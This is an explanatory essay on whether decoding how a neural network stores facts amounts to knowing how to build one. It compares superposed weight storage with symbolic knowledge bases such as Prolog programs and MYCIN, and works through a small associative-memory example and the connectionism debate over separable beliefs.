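# When Decoding What a Neural Network Knows Shows How to Build One That Knows It

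## What it means to read knowledge and to build it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Much of the work concerns factual knowledge: where a language model keeps the information that Paris is the capital of France, say, and how that information reaches the output. Behind some of the interest in such work, hopeful or worried, lies an inference that people seldom spell out. If we can decode how a system stores what it knows, we know how to make a system that knows it. ("Knows" means no more here than that the system gives the right answer when someone supplies the question.)

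For symbolic knowledge bases, of the sort that expert systems used, being able to read the knowledge is plainly enough to build it into another system. These knowledge bases store facts as separate statements, which a known inference program reads and uses. Anyone who can read the statements can type them into another machine, which will give the same answers if it runs the same program.

A neural network contains no such statements. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how developers start with random values, which a separate algorithm then adjusts over trillions of attempts at predicting the next word, to make the right word more likely. Anyone with access can print out all these numbers afterwards, but the printout does not explain the model. Whether the inference holds for networks therefore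 depends on what "decode" and "make" mean, and each word covers several quite different achievements.

### One fact, followed through a model

In this report, a fact is a link from a subject and a relation to an attribute. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) presents such facts as unfinished sentences, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) uses "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a competent model completes with "basketball". The subject is Michael Jordan, the relation is the sport he plays, and the attribute is basketball.

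The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, each list has 12,288 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds two things to every vector. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), the feed-forward part of the layer, works on each position by itself. Geva and colleagues write this as

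$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds. Nothing except attention carries information from one position to another. It therefore has to bring "Michael" to the place where "Jordan" stands, and later to bring something about the man to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. The parts that recognise the subject, look up its attributes and carry the right one to the output make up the retrieval circuit.

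A neural network uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network runs. The network computes activations separately for each input, so they change from sentence to sentence.

Sanderson and Sun show how an MLP could store the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. They suppose that one direction stands for the first name Michael, another for the surname Jordan and a third for basketball, all nearly at right angles. Attention has already put both names into the vector at "Jordan". The MLP multiplies that vector by a matrix, one row of which is the sum of the Michael and Jordan directions. The dot product of this row and the vector (multiply entry by entry, then add up) is 2 for Michael Jordan and 1 for Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan. A bias subtracts 1, and a function called a ReLU turns any negative number into zero.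 The result is the activation of one neuron, which is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other two. A second matrix has a column that points in the basketball direction. The MLP multiplies this column by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the vector, which now also encodes "basketball" for Michael Jordan. The same column could add the Chicago Bulls and the number 23 as well.

In this example, the fact is stored in one row, one bias and one column. Someone who found them could copy them into another network, but only if that network used the same directions for Michael, Jordan and basketball, which is already a large condition. Sanderson and Sun offer the example only as a picture of what an MLP could do, and they add that individual neurons very rarely represent one clean thing like Michael Jordan. GPT-3 has 96 MLPs with just under 50,000 neurons each, and these blocks hold about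 116 billion of its 175 billion weights. Most of the model's knowledge is presumably in these blocks, but not stored as one fact per neuron.

### Distributed is not the same as superposed

In the classic account of the alternative, *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart wrote that a pattern of activity over many units represents each item, and that each unit helps to represent many items. These are two properties, and a code can have one without the other. A code is *distributed* when it encodes one item across many units or weights, and *superposed* when it encodes many items in the same units or weights, so that each of them carries parts of many items. Usage varies. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, whereas the philosopher Tim van Gelder, in his thesis *Distributed Representation*, treated it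 as the essence of distributed representation.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of distributed representation, using an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A network could give each of the sixteen combinations its own neuron. It could also use eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape. A green square would then switch on two neurons, each with a meaning that one could look up. In the most extreme form of superposition, the network would use only four neurons and give each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern of on and off, much as four binary digits can write any number from 0 to 15. Each neuron would be on for half of the objects, for reasons unrelated to colour or shape. An observer could learn almost nothing from a single neuron, and the patterns for two objects shown at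 once would garble each other.

In the eight-neuron code, all green objects also share a neuron, but that neuron represents the color they have in common. This kind of sharing is harmless, and facts about basketball players might share weights for the same reason. Sharing makes a store of facts hard to read when the facts are unrelated.

A rotation can also make a code look superposed. If two neurons represent one item along the direction (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both items. But the directions are at right angles, so a measurement along one picks up nothing of the other, and rotating the axes would give each item its own axis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by directions rather than by neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still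 recover each one to a stated tolerance.

Overlap can make different inputs indistinguishable, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates by storing three colours in two numbers. Red, green and blue become three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red at one-third strength lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two-thirds each of green and blue, because the green and blue arrows together cancel two-thirds of the red. Limiting each colour to at most two of the three arrows removes the ambiguity, but it also excludes salmon and white. Similarly, superposition in a network works as long as few items are present at a time. When the network recalls one item, the error added by other stored items is called cross-talk.

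Weights can be superposed as well as activations. Van Gelder's definition, as LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports it, covers both different items represented as patterns over the same units and "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights". On any one input, most features are absent from the activations, which helps a decoder tell the rest apart, but the weights hold every fact all the time. Hinton and colleagues explained in 1986 that a pattern that is not active does not exist anywhere in the network. The network can re-create it because training has adjusted the connection strengths, but each connection helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to where a particular memory is stored.

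Researchers use different tools to study a network's active features and the weights that produce them. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from many recorded activations, can show which features are active on a given input, but they do not by themselves show which weights produced those features. Shi and colleagues list a separate family of methods for that, which split the weights into components.

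How much a real model superposes its facts has to be measured, and it may vary from fact to fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report sparse "entity cells" that give localised access to what a model knows about some entities. This doesn't mean the knowledge is stored in those cells, but access to it is more localised than the 1986 picture suggests.

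### What one can read, and what one can build

A claim that researchers have decoded a network's knowledge may refer to any of three things. The first is *content*, the few million facts the network stores, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. The second is *mechanism*, how the weights yield those facts when the network is asked a question. The third is *production*, the process that set the weights, including the training data, the architecture and the learning rule.

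Content is the exception, because getting it hardly requires looking inside the network. One can ask the network questions and write down the answers. Mechanism is much harder to get, and a partial reading is easily mistaken for a full one. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature that people can describe well.

Developers already understand how to produce networks better than they understand how to read them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights that no one can follow. They also describe the strongest form of the inference from reading to building, in which a really good reading of mechanism would supply an intermediate language that people could use to write powerful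 networks directly, with no learning procedure.

They doubted it could be done for anything complicated, because most of what a capable network contains comes from the world and can't be reduced to a short description. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, and no short principle yields all of that. The argument seems right about short descriptions, but it is less clear that it counts against building such a network, since a machine could in principle write a long list of facts into weights without anyone grasping the whole list.

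"Make a system that knows it" is just as vague. The easiest way is to copy the file of weights, which gives a second system all the knowledge of the first without anyone having to read it. Nobody would call that knowing how to make one, because someone who can only copy the file cannot pick out some of the facts, correct them or move them into a network of a different size. Lillicrap and Kording held that an architecture and its weights, on their own, are of little use beyond the exact task the network already performs. Developers now routinely adapt downloaded weights to new jobs, but they do it by training them further, which rather supports the point.

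Apart from plain copying, there are four things one might build.

| Build | What it consists of | Reading it seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| External copy | A database of the facts, outside any network | Content |
| Edited model | An existing network with some weights changed, so that it gives a new answer about Jordan | Content of the facts in question, and enough mechanism to choose the weights |
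| Store written by hand | Weights that someone computes from a list of facts by formula, without training | Content, and some mechanism that works |
| Newly trained model | A fresh network that learns from text stating the facts | Content, and production |

Content appears in every row, and it is the reading that depends least on decoding weights. The third row also needs care because it requires a mechanism that works, which may not be the mechanism of any network that anyone has read. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that turns a list of facts into the weights of a working MLP with no training, but leaves open whether its theory explains how ordinary pretrained models store facts. An earlier post from the same Stanford group, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), contrasts this kind of construction with the "forensic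 approach" of poking at a trained model's neurons to find where its facts are stored. If the construction succeeds without the forensics, it shows that people can write facts into weights, but not that they learned how by reading a network.

### Why people care whether the inference holds

Interpretability is often defended as safety research, with the argument that people can better control a system they understand. If understanding a system also means knowing how to build one, the same findings help anyone who wants to build more powerful systems. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) discusses the worry that such findings might advance capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, faster than they advance safety. One commenter on the post objected that the evidence did not support this worry. Another replied that interpretability had been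 harmless only because it was not yet any good. This second commenter would expect large effects on capabilities from a tool that showed how AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, chooses its moves, well enough for someone to rewrite it by hand in the programming language C and discard the network. The commenter also thought that any lesser understanding would not do much for safety.

There is some evidence for a milder version of the worry, that analysis can speed up building. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with numerous fundamental improvements to models, though he grants that much of it was free-form analysis rather than the structured kind that interpretability researchers usually publish. These improvements don't support the stronger inference that decoding what a model knows shows how to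 build another that knows it, because a better design for attention doesn't copy any particular model's knowledge.

Developers have built very capable models without understanding their mechanisms. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University, quoted in Quanta Magazine, compares the work to growing tomatoes, where one plants, waters and weeds and still has no idea how the plant works. This shows that people can build a model without being able to read its knowledge, but not whether reading that knowledge is enough to build one. If it is enough, a complete account of how a model stores its knowledge is also a blueprint, and there is a case for guarding it. If it is not, researchers could publish what a model knows, and perhaps even how it retrieves it, without giving anyone the means to make another.

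## The standard to meet: knowledge bases that run as written

In Prolog, a programming language based on logic, a program can consist of nothing but statements, and an interpreter draws conclusions from them. Here is a complete program of three lines:

```
plays(jordan, basketball).
plays(phelps, swimming).
athlete(X) :- plays(X, Y).
```

The first two lines are facts. The third is a rule: X is an athlete if X plays some Y. If a user asks what Jordan plays, the interpreter looks for a matching line and returns "basketball". If the user asks whether Jordan is an athlete, no line states the answer, so the interpreter uses the rule and looks for anything Jordan plays.

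The three lines give the same answers on another machine with the same interpreter. Deleting the first line removes Jordan's sport and leaves Phelps's alone. The interpreter also no longer derives that Jordan is an athlete, because that conclusion depended on the deleted line. The conclusion would still follow if the file also recorded that Jordan played baseball, as he did in 1994.

### Why the copy works

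The lines are separate, so an editor can remove them or carry them over one at a time. The same is true of the links in a semantic network, which is a web of labelled links between concepts. The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon later contrasted semantic networks with neural networks.

The copyist also has to know how the interpreter works, since the lines do nothing on their own. After the deletion, a standard Prolog interpreter returns "no" when asked whether Jordan plays basketball, because it treats whatever it cannot prove as false. A different interpreter could return "unknown" from the same two remaining lines.

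Finally, each line means the same thing whatever else the file contains. A line such as "everyone not listed above plays tennis" would break this condition, because its meaning would change whenever someone added or deleted a name.

Moving a single line into a different knowledge base also requires that both use names the same way. If the second file uses "jordan" for the country, the copied line makes no sense there. The row of weights in Sanderson and Sun's example had the same problem with its directions, but a person can see a clash of names and fix it with search and replace.

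People can read the text of such a program as a list of claims about the world, and the same text determines what the machine does. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, Smith (1982) argued for analysing what a program's symbols stand for separately from the behaviour they produce, so that the two could then be related properly. The thesis's prologue contains the *knowledge representation hypothesis*, which Rapaport (2004) quotes in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, any intelligent mechanical process has structural ingredients that outside observers "naturally take" to represent, in propositions, the knowledge that the whole process exhibits. Whatever observers make of them, these ingredients also play "a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour. "Formal" means that the machine reacts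 to the shape of the symbols and not to their meaning.

Something can meet one requirement and fail the other. A neural network's weights cause its behaviour, but nobody naturally reads them as propositions. A written list of the network's answers can be read as propositions, but it plays no part in producing those answers. Smith's hypothesis covers every intelligent process, but the argument here depends only on some systems meeting both requirements, as the three-line program does.

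Kowalski (1979), in *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, explains why the copyist can ignore so much of what the machine does. An algorithm has a logic component, which is the knowledge it uses, and a control component, which is the strategy for using it. The logic fixes what the algorithm means, and the control affects only its efficiency. One interpreter might start from the question and work back to the facts. Another might list every athlete in advance and look the answer up. Jordan is an athlete either way. (In practice "only its efficiency" covers a good deal, since some Prolog programs with their lines in a bad order search forever and never answer.)

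One can also describe what a system knows without mentioning symbols. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed a level of description above data structures and the programs that work on them. At this *knowledge level*, an observer lists the system's knowledge and goals, and predicts that it will choose an action it knows will lead to a goal. Murdock (1997) summarises this as a distinction between the content of information and its form and access mechanisms. The three-line program and a neural network could have the same knowledge in Newell's sense and nothing else in common. So a knowledge-level description, which is roughly what "content" means here, doesn't specify how to build the system. Symbolic knowledge bases are unusual because someone who reads the symbols learns both what the system knows and how to build it.

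### Taking the medicine out of MYCIN

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, provided a much better test of real expertise than three lines about athletes. It stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. The alcoholic rule, for example, has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is evidence for pneumococcus (certainty factor 0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2).

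A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules. It started from a goal, such as finding the organisms to treat, and collected the rules whose conclusions concerned that goal. Each condition it could not yet evaluate became a new goal, and if no rule helped, the engine prompted the doctor for the answer.

MYCIN's knowledge was good enough to be worth copying. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) collected prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases from MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists and three less senior people, and added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists rated them all without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty and 30% for a medical student. MYCIN received only two more acceptances out of 80 than the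 best faculty member, which suggests it did about as well as the faculty specialists on this small set of cases.

MYCIN's designers believed that all of its medical knowledge was in its rules. If so, one could replace those rules with rules about another subject and leave the engine unchanged. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, describes how Bill van Melle began to test this in the autumn of 1974 with the service manual for a 1975 Pontiac. He wrote fifteen rules for the car's horn circuit. One of them locates a break in the wiring when the horn is dead, the relay doesn't click and a test lamp lights at a certain terminal.

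The horn rules supported the designers' belief, but they also exposed a few places where the engine was still specific to medicine. The code sometimes used the word "organism" where it meant "cause". The group then developed the engine as a separate product, named EMYCIN for "Essential MYCIN", and rebuilt MYCIN as one more set of rules running on it.

*Experience Using EMYCIN* (Bennett and Engelmore, 1981) describes SACON, a set of 170 rules that advises engineers on how to analyse structures such as the wing of a Boeing 747. SACON revealed only a few minor traces of EMYCIN's medical origin, mainly in the wording of questions and advice.

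PUFF, which interprets lung tests, brought the method into daily hospital use. Physiologists at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco had found it hard to write an algorithm for reading these tests. Stating their criteria as EMYCIN rules was much easier, as Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) report in *PUFF*. The first version had 64 rules, which referred to 59 quantities such as total lung capacity. Under one rule, there is suggestive evidence of moderate airway obstruction if, for example, mid-expiratory flow is between 35% and 45% of the predicted value and forced vital capacity is above 80%.

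The team tried the rules on 107 past cases and revised them until the physician who had supplied the expertise was satisfied. They then froze the system and ran it on 144 new cases, which that physician and one from a different medical centre also interpreted. Two diagnoses counted as agreeing if they differed by no more than one degree of severity, except that "normal" and "mild" did not count as agreeing.

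| Pair | Agreement on 144 new cases |
|---|---|
| PUFF and the physician who supplied its expertise | 96% |
| PUFF and the outside physician | 89% |
| The two physicians | 92% |

The 96% is inflated because the team had tuned PUFF to this man's judgement. Agreement with the outside physician is a better test, and he agreed with PUFF almost as often as with his colleague. By the time Aikins and colleagues wrote their paper, PUFF had interpreted more than 4,000 cases, and the hospital's physiologists accepted about 85% of its reports unchanged.

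PUFF also kept working after it was moved off its original interpreter, EMYCIN. The hospital could not practically run EMYCIN on its own small computer, so the team translated the rules into procedures in BASIC, an ordinary programming language, and the hospital version grew to 400 rules. They could do this because EMYCIN's reasoning was simple enough to reproduce. However, changes to one version were later sometimes difficult to make in the other.

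PUFF shows that EMYCIN's engine contained little or no knowledge of infections, because people could replace the rules and get a competent system for a different job. It does not show that anyone learned about lungs by reading MYCIN. The direct evidence that people can read the knowledge in one system and carry it to another is that they rebuilt MYCIN on EMYCIN and translated PUFF into BASIC.

### Rules that lean on other rules

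*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, explains that the designers meant each rule to be a chunk of knowledge that people could use, understand or change independently of the rest. But Aikins and colleagues found that changing one of PUFF's rules sometimes unexpectedly altered the behaviour of others.

Clancey (1983) looked into why in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. He had tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program for medical students and found its rules much harder to teach from than he expected. In the alcoholic rule, only the fifth condition is evidence about the organism. The fourth is a screen that keeps the program from asking about a child's drinking. The first three place the rule in a context, and their order makes the engine determine whether the patient has meningitis before checking whether the meningitis is bacterial. The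 order of the conditions therefore holds part of MYCIN's diagnostic strategy, even though "A and B" is the same as "B and A" in logic.

The order of the rules matters too. MYCIN tries them by number, and the numbers reflect only when somebody entered them. The alcoholic rule is number 535 and a similar rule about steroids is number 543, so MYCIN considers alcohol before steroids for no medical reason.

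This doesn't matter to someone who copies the whole rule base along with the engine. Kowalski's division holds well enough for that purpose, because copying the rules' conditions also copies the strategy. But anyone who wants to read the strategy will have difficulty, because the rule authors mixed it in with the medical knowledge and didn't label it.

A few of the medical program's rules also break the condition that an entry's meaning should not depend on the others, which is the "everyone else plays tennis" problem. One such rule gives some weight to two slow-growing kinds of organism if the program has no information on the organism's need for oxygen and the culture is more than two days old. The engine tries this rule after all the ordinary rules on the question, and applies it only if they have reached no conclusion. So an editor who deletes one of those ordinary rules may cause the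 program to draw a new conclusion.

Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* fixed much of this by separating the strategy from the medicine. The new system had general instructions, such as to pursue the unusual causes of a disease if there are any, and a separate classification of diseases to apply them to. Clancey reports that the conversion took many hours of consultation with the people who had written MYCIN's rules. Anyone with the engine could run those rules, but even a member of the project needed the rule writers' help to work out what some of them were for.

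### Reasons the rules leave out

Clancey's best-known example is a rule that MYCIN uses to choose a drug: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975, soon after he joined the project, on why this rule was so hard to understand. It is hard because it leaves out the reasoning that connects the patient's age to the advice. Tetracycline binds in a child's growing bones and discolours the permanent teeth, and doctors avoid it because people do not want blackened teeth.

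MYCIN can prescribe correctly for an ordinary child without any of this, but a doctor needs it for unusual cases. If a young patient has an infection that might be fatal and tetracycline is the drug that would work, the doctor may decide to accept the stained teeth and prescribe it anyway. Someone who knows only the rule cannot tell whether breaking it would stain the child's teeth or kill the child.

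Clancey's other case involves patients in the San Francisco Bay Area with a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. These patients had caught it without going there, because freak winds had carried the organism to them. Someone who knows how the disease spreads can make sense of this, but MYCIN could not, because it had no rule for such cases and no model of infection to reason from.

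MYCIN's knowledge base also leaves out much background. It never states that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Wallis and Shortliffe point to a rule that pairs two antibiotics without explaining that they are paired because they work better together against certain serious infections. The certainty factors are ambiguous too. Clancey explains that each one combines how strongly the evidence points to an organism with how important it is to consider that organism when choosing treatment, and readers can't separate the two.

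Rules that differ greatly in reliability can also look alike. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives the example of a chance association, that left-handed people at one institution have had proportionally more *E. coli* infections, and a definition, that all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods. Both would take the same if-then form, which doesn't show that only the definition is safe to use at another hospital.

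The authors could have written down more of the reasons, but some may never have been in the expert's head. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or explained them so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reporting steps they normally went through. Clancey later came to doubt that a justification proves a rule correct, and in the 1993 article describes such explanations as rationales that people supply afterwards, which help others interpret and improve the rule.

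### How the authors came by the rules

Reading a rule base also doesn't help much in writing the next one. A system can't work in its field until somebody has gotten the relevant knowledge from an expert and put it into a form the program can use. Bennett and Engelmore call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls this work knowledge engineering, and it was slow. SACON took about two months of an expert's time to work out the task and formulate the rules, and about two more months to implement and test them, or roughly four hours for each of its 170 rules. CLOT, a prototype for bleeding disorders, went faster, taking about 60 hours for some 60 rules. But its knowledge came from a third-year medical student, and no acknowledged expert had refined it.

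Typing took little of that time. At the start, the engineers were new to the subject and the expert did not know what such a system could use. SACON advanced most when an engineer pretended to be EMYCIN, asking the expert for the next rule the program would need and applying it by hand. Bennett and Engelmore warn that without an agreed outline of the reasoning, experts tend to produce "a confused and unusable web of facts".

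The finished rules keep hardly any trace of this. MYCIN had slots where an author could note a justification or a reference to the literature, but the program could not reason with that text. According to Yu and colleagues, its knowledge came from specialists' experience, published series of cases and hundreds of patient records at three hospitals. Nobody could trace the alcoholic rule back to the patients behind it, or tell from PUFF's rules which of the 107 cases had led the team to change which rule.

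A symbolic rule base gives its reader the content that its authors put in. Together with the engine, it also gives the whole mechanism that turns this content into answers, though the strategy takes some work to find. That is enough to build a second system with the same knowledge, as the rebuilding of MYCIN showed. But the rule base contains almost nothing about how the knowledge was produced, so a builder who wants to extend the system to a new disease has to go back to the experts.

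To meet this standard, someone who decodes a neural network would have to find its facts as separate items that still work after someone moves them. They would not have to recover why the facts are true or how training put them there, because MYCIN's readers could not do that either.

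## Checking whether the facts share weights

If each fact in a neural network had its own weights, someone could find those weights and delete or move them, like the lines of a Prolog program. But if many facts share the same weights, a single fact may have no separate weights to delete or move. A network with only two weights can show how this sharing works and how it affects attempts to read or edit the network.

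### Three facts in two weights

Suppose the network has to store whether each of three people plays basketball. Michael Jordan does, LeBron James does, and the swimmer Michael Phelps doesn't. Each person has a *key*, the vector that the network receives when someone asks about them. Each answer has a *value*, here +1 for yes and −1 for no. (In a language model the value would be a vector as well, like the basketball direction in Sanderson and Sun's example.)

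A linear associative memory stores the facts by multiplying each value by its key and adding up the results:

$$W = \sum_i v_i\,k_i$$

To recall fact $j$, the network takes the dot product of $W$ and the key $k_j$:

$$W\cdot k_j = v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j)$$

If every key has length 1, the first term is the value that belongs to the key in the question. The rest is cross-talk, in which every other fact adds its own value multiplied by the overlap between its key and the key in the question. A fact whose key is at right angles to that key has no overlap with it, so it adds nothing.

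A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so three people have to overlap. Put their keys 120 degrees apart, like the three colours in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' example. Jordan gets (1, 0), James gets (−1/2, √3/2) and Phelps gets (−1/2, −√3/2). The dot product of any two is −1/2. With the values +1, +1 and −1, the sum is

$$W = (1, 0) + \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) - \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) = (1, \sqrt3)$$

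The table gives the network's output for each person, first for these three facts and then for three other sets of facts.

| What someone stores | W | Jordan | James | Phelps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan +1, James +1, Phelps −1 | (1, √3) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| A single fact with key (1/2, √3/2) and value 2 | (1, √3) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Jordan +1, James +1 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Jordan +1, James +1, Phelps +1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

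With the original three facts, all the signs are right, so two weights are enough to answer three questions. When the question is about Jordan, James adds −1/2 and Phelps adds +1/2, which cancel. When it is about Phelps, Jordan and James each add −1/2, which makes the "no" stronger than it should be.

A single fact about a fourth person, whose key points directly away from Phelps's, gives exactly the same weights. So the weights alone don't determine which facts were stored. Knowing the three keys isn't enough either, because they add up to zero. Adding the same amount to all three values leaves $W$ unchanged, so the values 0, 0 and −2 would also give (1, √3). A reader who knows the keys and also knows that every value is +1 or −1 can work out the facts, because only one such combination fits. But $W$ contains neither the keys nor the rule that values are +1 or −1. In a larger network, the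 keys come from earlier layers, and what a value means depends on the later layers that use it.

Editing the facts works less well than reading them. Subtracting Phelps's contribution to delete his fact leaves (1/2, √3/2), but the network still returns −1 for him because the cross-talk from Jordan and James happens to equal the answer that was removed. If Phelps takes up basketball and an editor changes his value to +1, the weights become (0, 0). The network then returns 0 for all three athletes, so correcting one fact has erased all three.

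This example is about as bad as cross-talk can get, because the keys overlap so much. If the keys were at right angles, like the earlier pair (1, 1) and (1, −1), each fact would still involve both weights, but an editor could change either fact without affecting the other.

### Sixteen propositions about animals

Nobody trained the two-weight network, but in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a network and then looked for its facts, as part of an argument about human memory. People ordinarily think of beliefs as separate items, so Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, it contains no such separate items, and beliefs in the everyday sense do not exist. They took no position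 on whether human memory does work that way.

Ramsey and colleagues' Network A has 16 input units, one output unit, and four hidden units between them. The first eight inputs encode an animal and the last eight a property. "Dogs" is 11000011 and "have fur" is 00001111. The output should be close to 1 for a true proposition and close to 0 for a false one. They trained the network on 16 propositions, ten true (such as "fish have gills") and six false (such as "fish have fleas"). They used backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the error, and stopped when every true proposition scored above 0.9 and every false one below 0.1.

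They found no part of the trained network that represented any single proposition. Every answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, and each of these contributes to the answers for many propositions.

Network A was trained on "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs", which it also correctly classified as true. It classified "Cats have scales", another new statement, as false. Overlap between the input codes may explain its answer to "Cats have legs". All eight inputs that are on for that statement are also on for "Cats have fleas", which the network had learned as true. Six of them are on for "Dogs have legs", which is also true, but six are on for "Fish have legs", which is false. The answer therefore depends on how training balanced these overlapping cases.

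A linear associative memory does something similar. Given a key that was never stored, it outputs only cross-talk. This cross-talk counts as an error when it corrupts a stored fact, but as generalisation when it produces a correct new one. Network A has no entry for "Cats have legs" that an editor could remove, because no one stored that fact.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and the researchers could not match any of the differences to the extra proposition. They contrasted this with a semantic network, where you can remove a single proposition, as in a Prolog program, and check which propositions a particular search used. For instance, a search of their example network might end without reaching "cats have paws".

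The comparison of A with B is weaker evidence than it looks. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even when they learn the same things. Some of the widespread differences between A and B may therefore have come from their starting weights rather than from the added proposition about fish eggs. Ramsey and colleagues did not train a second network on the original sixteen propositions to see how much it would differ from the first.

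A network can mix its facts together even when it has plenty of weights. Network A has 68 connections and five biases, so it has 73 adjustable numbers for sixteen yes-or-no answers. The two-weight example didn't have enough weights to keep three facts apart. Network A may have had enough, but backpropagation only rewarded correct answers, not keeping the facts separate.

### Whether the facts might be separate after all

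Several philosophers replied that Network A might contain separate representations in a less obvious place, such as the hidden units. When the network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units have activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12. Another proposition produces a different set of four numbers. Each proposition therefore has its own point in a four-dimensional space, and one could call that point the network's representation of it.

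*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) had already given a reason to take such patterns seriously. Where a traditional model uses one symbol, a neural network typically uses the activities of many units. Smolensky called these activities subsymbols, and an analyst working at a higher level can combine them into something like the original symbol. On this view, a pattern may have a clear meaning even if no single unit does.

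Ramsey and colleagues answered that such patterns are temporary, as Hinton and colleagues had pointed out in 1986. People believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while they are thinking about something else. The same answer applies to copying. The pattern for "Dogs have fur" is a result of running the network, and someone who writes down its four numbers has not copied whatever makes the network produce them. Smolensky located that in the weights, which play the role that a program plays in an ordinary computer.

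One could instead identify the stored fact with the network's disposition to produce that pattern. A disposition lasts even when it isn't exercised, just as sugar stays soluble when dry. But the same weights give Network A all its dispositions, and Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to say that one was active on a given occasion while another was not.

The philosopher Andy Clark accepted that such networks superpose what they store, and even called the storage "inextricably mushy". But he thought we could still tell whether a belief caused an action, without finding a separate part of the network for it. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would still have dialled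 without believing that cats have fur.

Stich objected that the test fails when a second belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose a butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying because of what he knows about the train. If he had not known about the train, he might well have thought of the hotel and drawn the same conclusion. By Clark's test, his belief about the train then did not cause his conclusion, although it was what convinced him.

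The two-weight network has this problem. Without the fact about Phelps, it still returns −1 for Phelps, so by Clark's test the stored fact plays no part in its own recall. Researchers who remove part of a network and check whether the answer changes are running a version of Clark's test. If the answer stays the same, they cannot conclude that the part held nothing relevant to it.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that distributed networks lack a discrete part for each proposition, but argued that a stored proposition could still be a cause. Geneticists can treat a gene as a single thing with its own effect on the body, even if its chemical structure has no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. In the same way, a belief could be a single item in psychology without being a single part of the network. Egan's example was the gene for sickle-cell anaemia,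 which fits the argument poorly because a single changed letter of DNA causes that disease.

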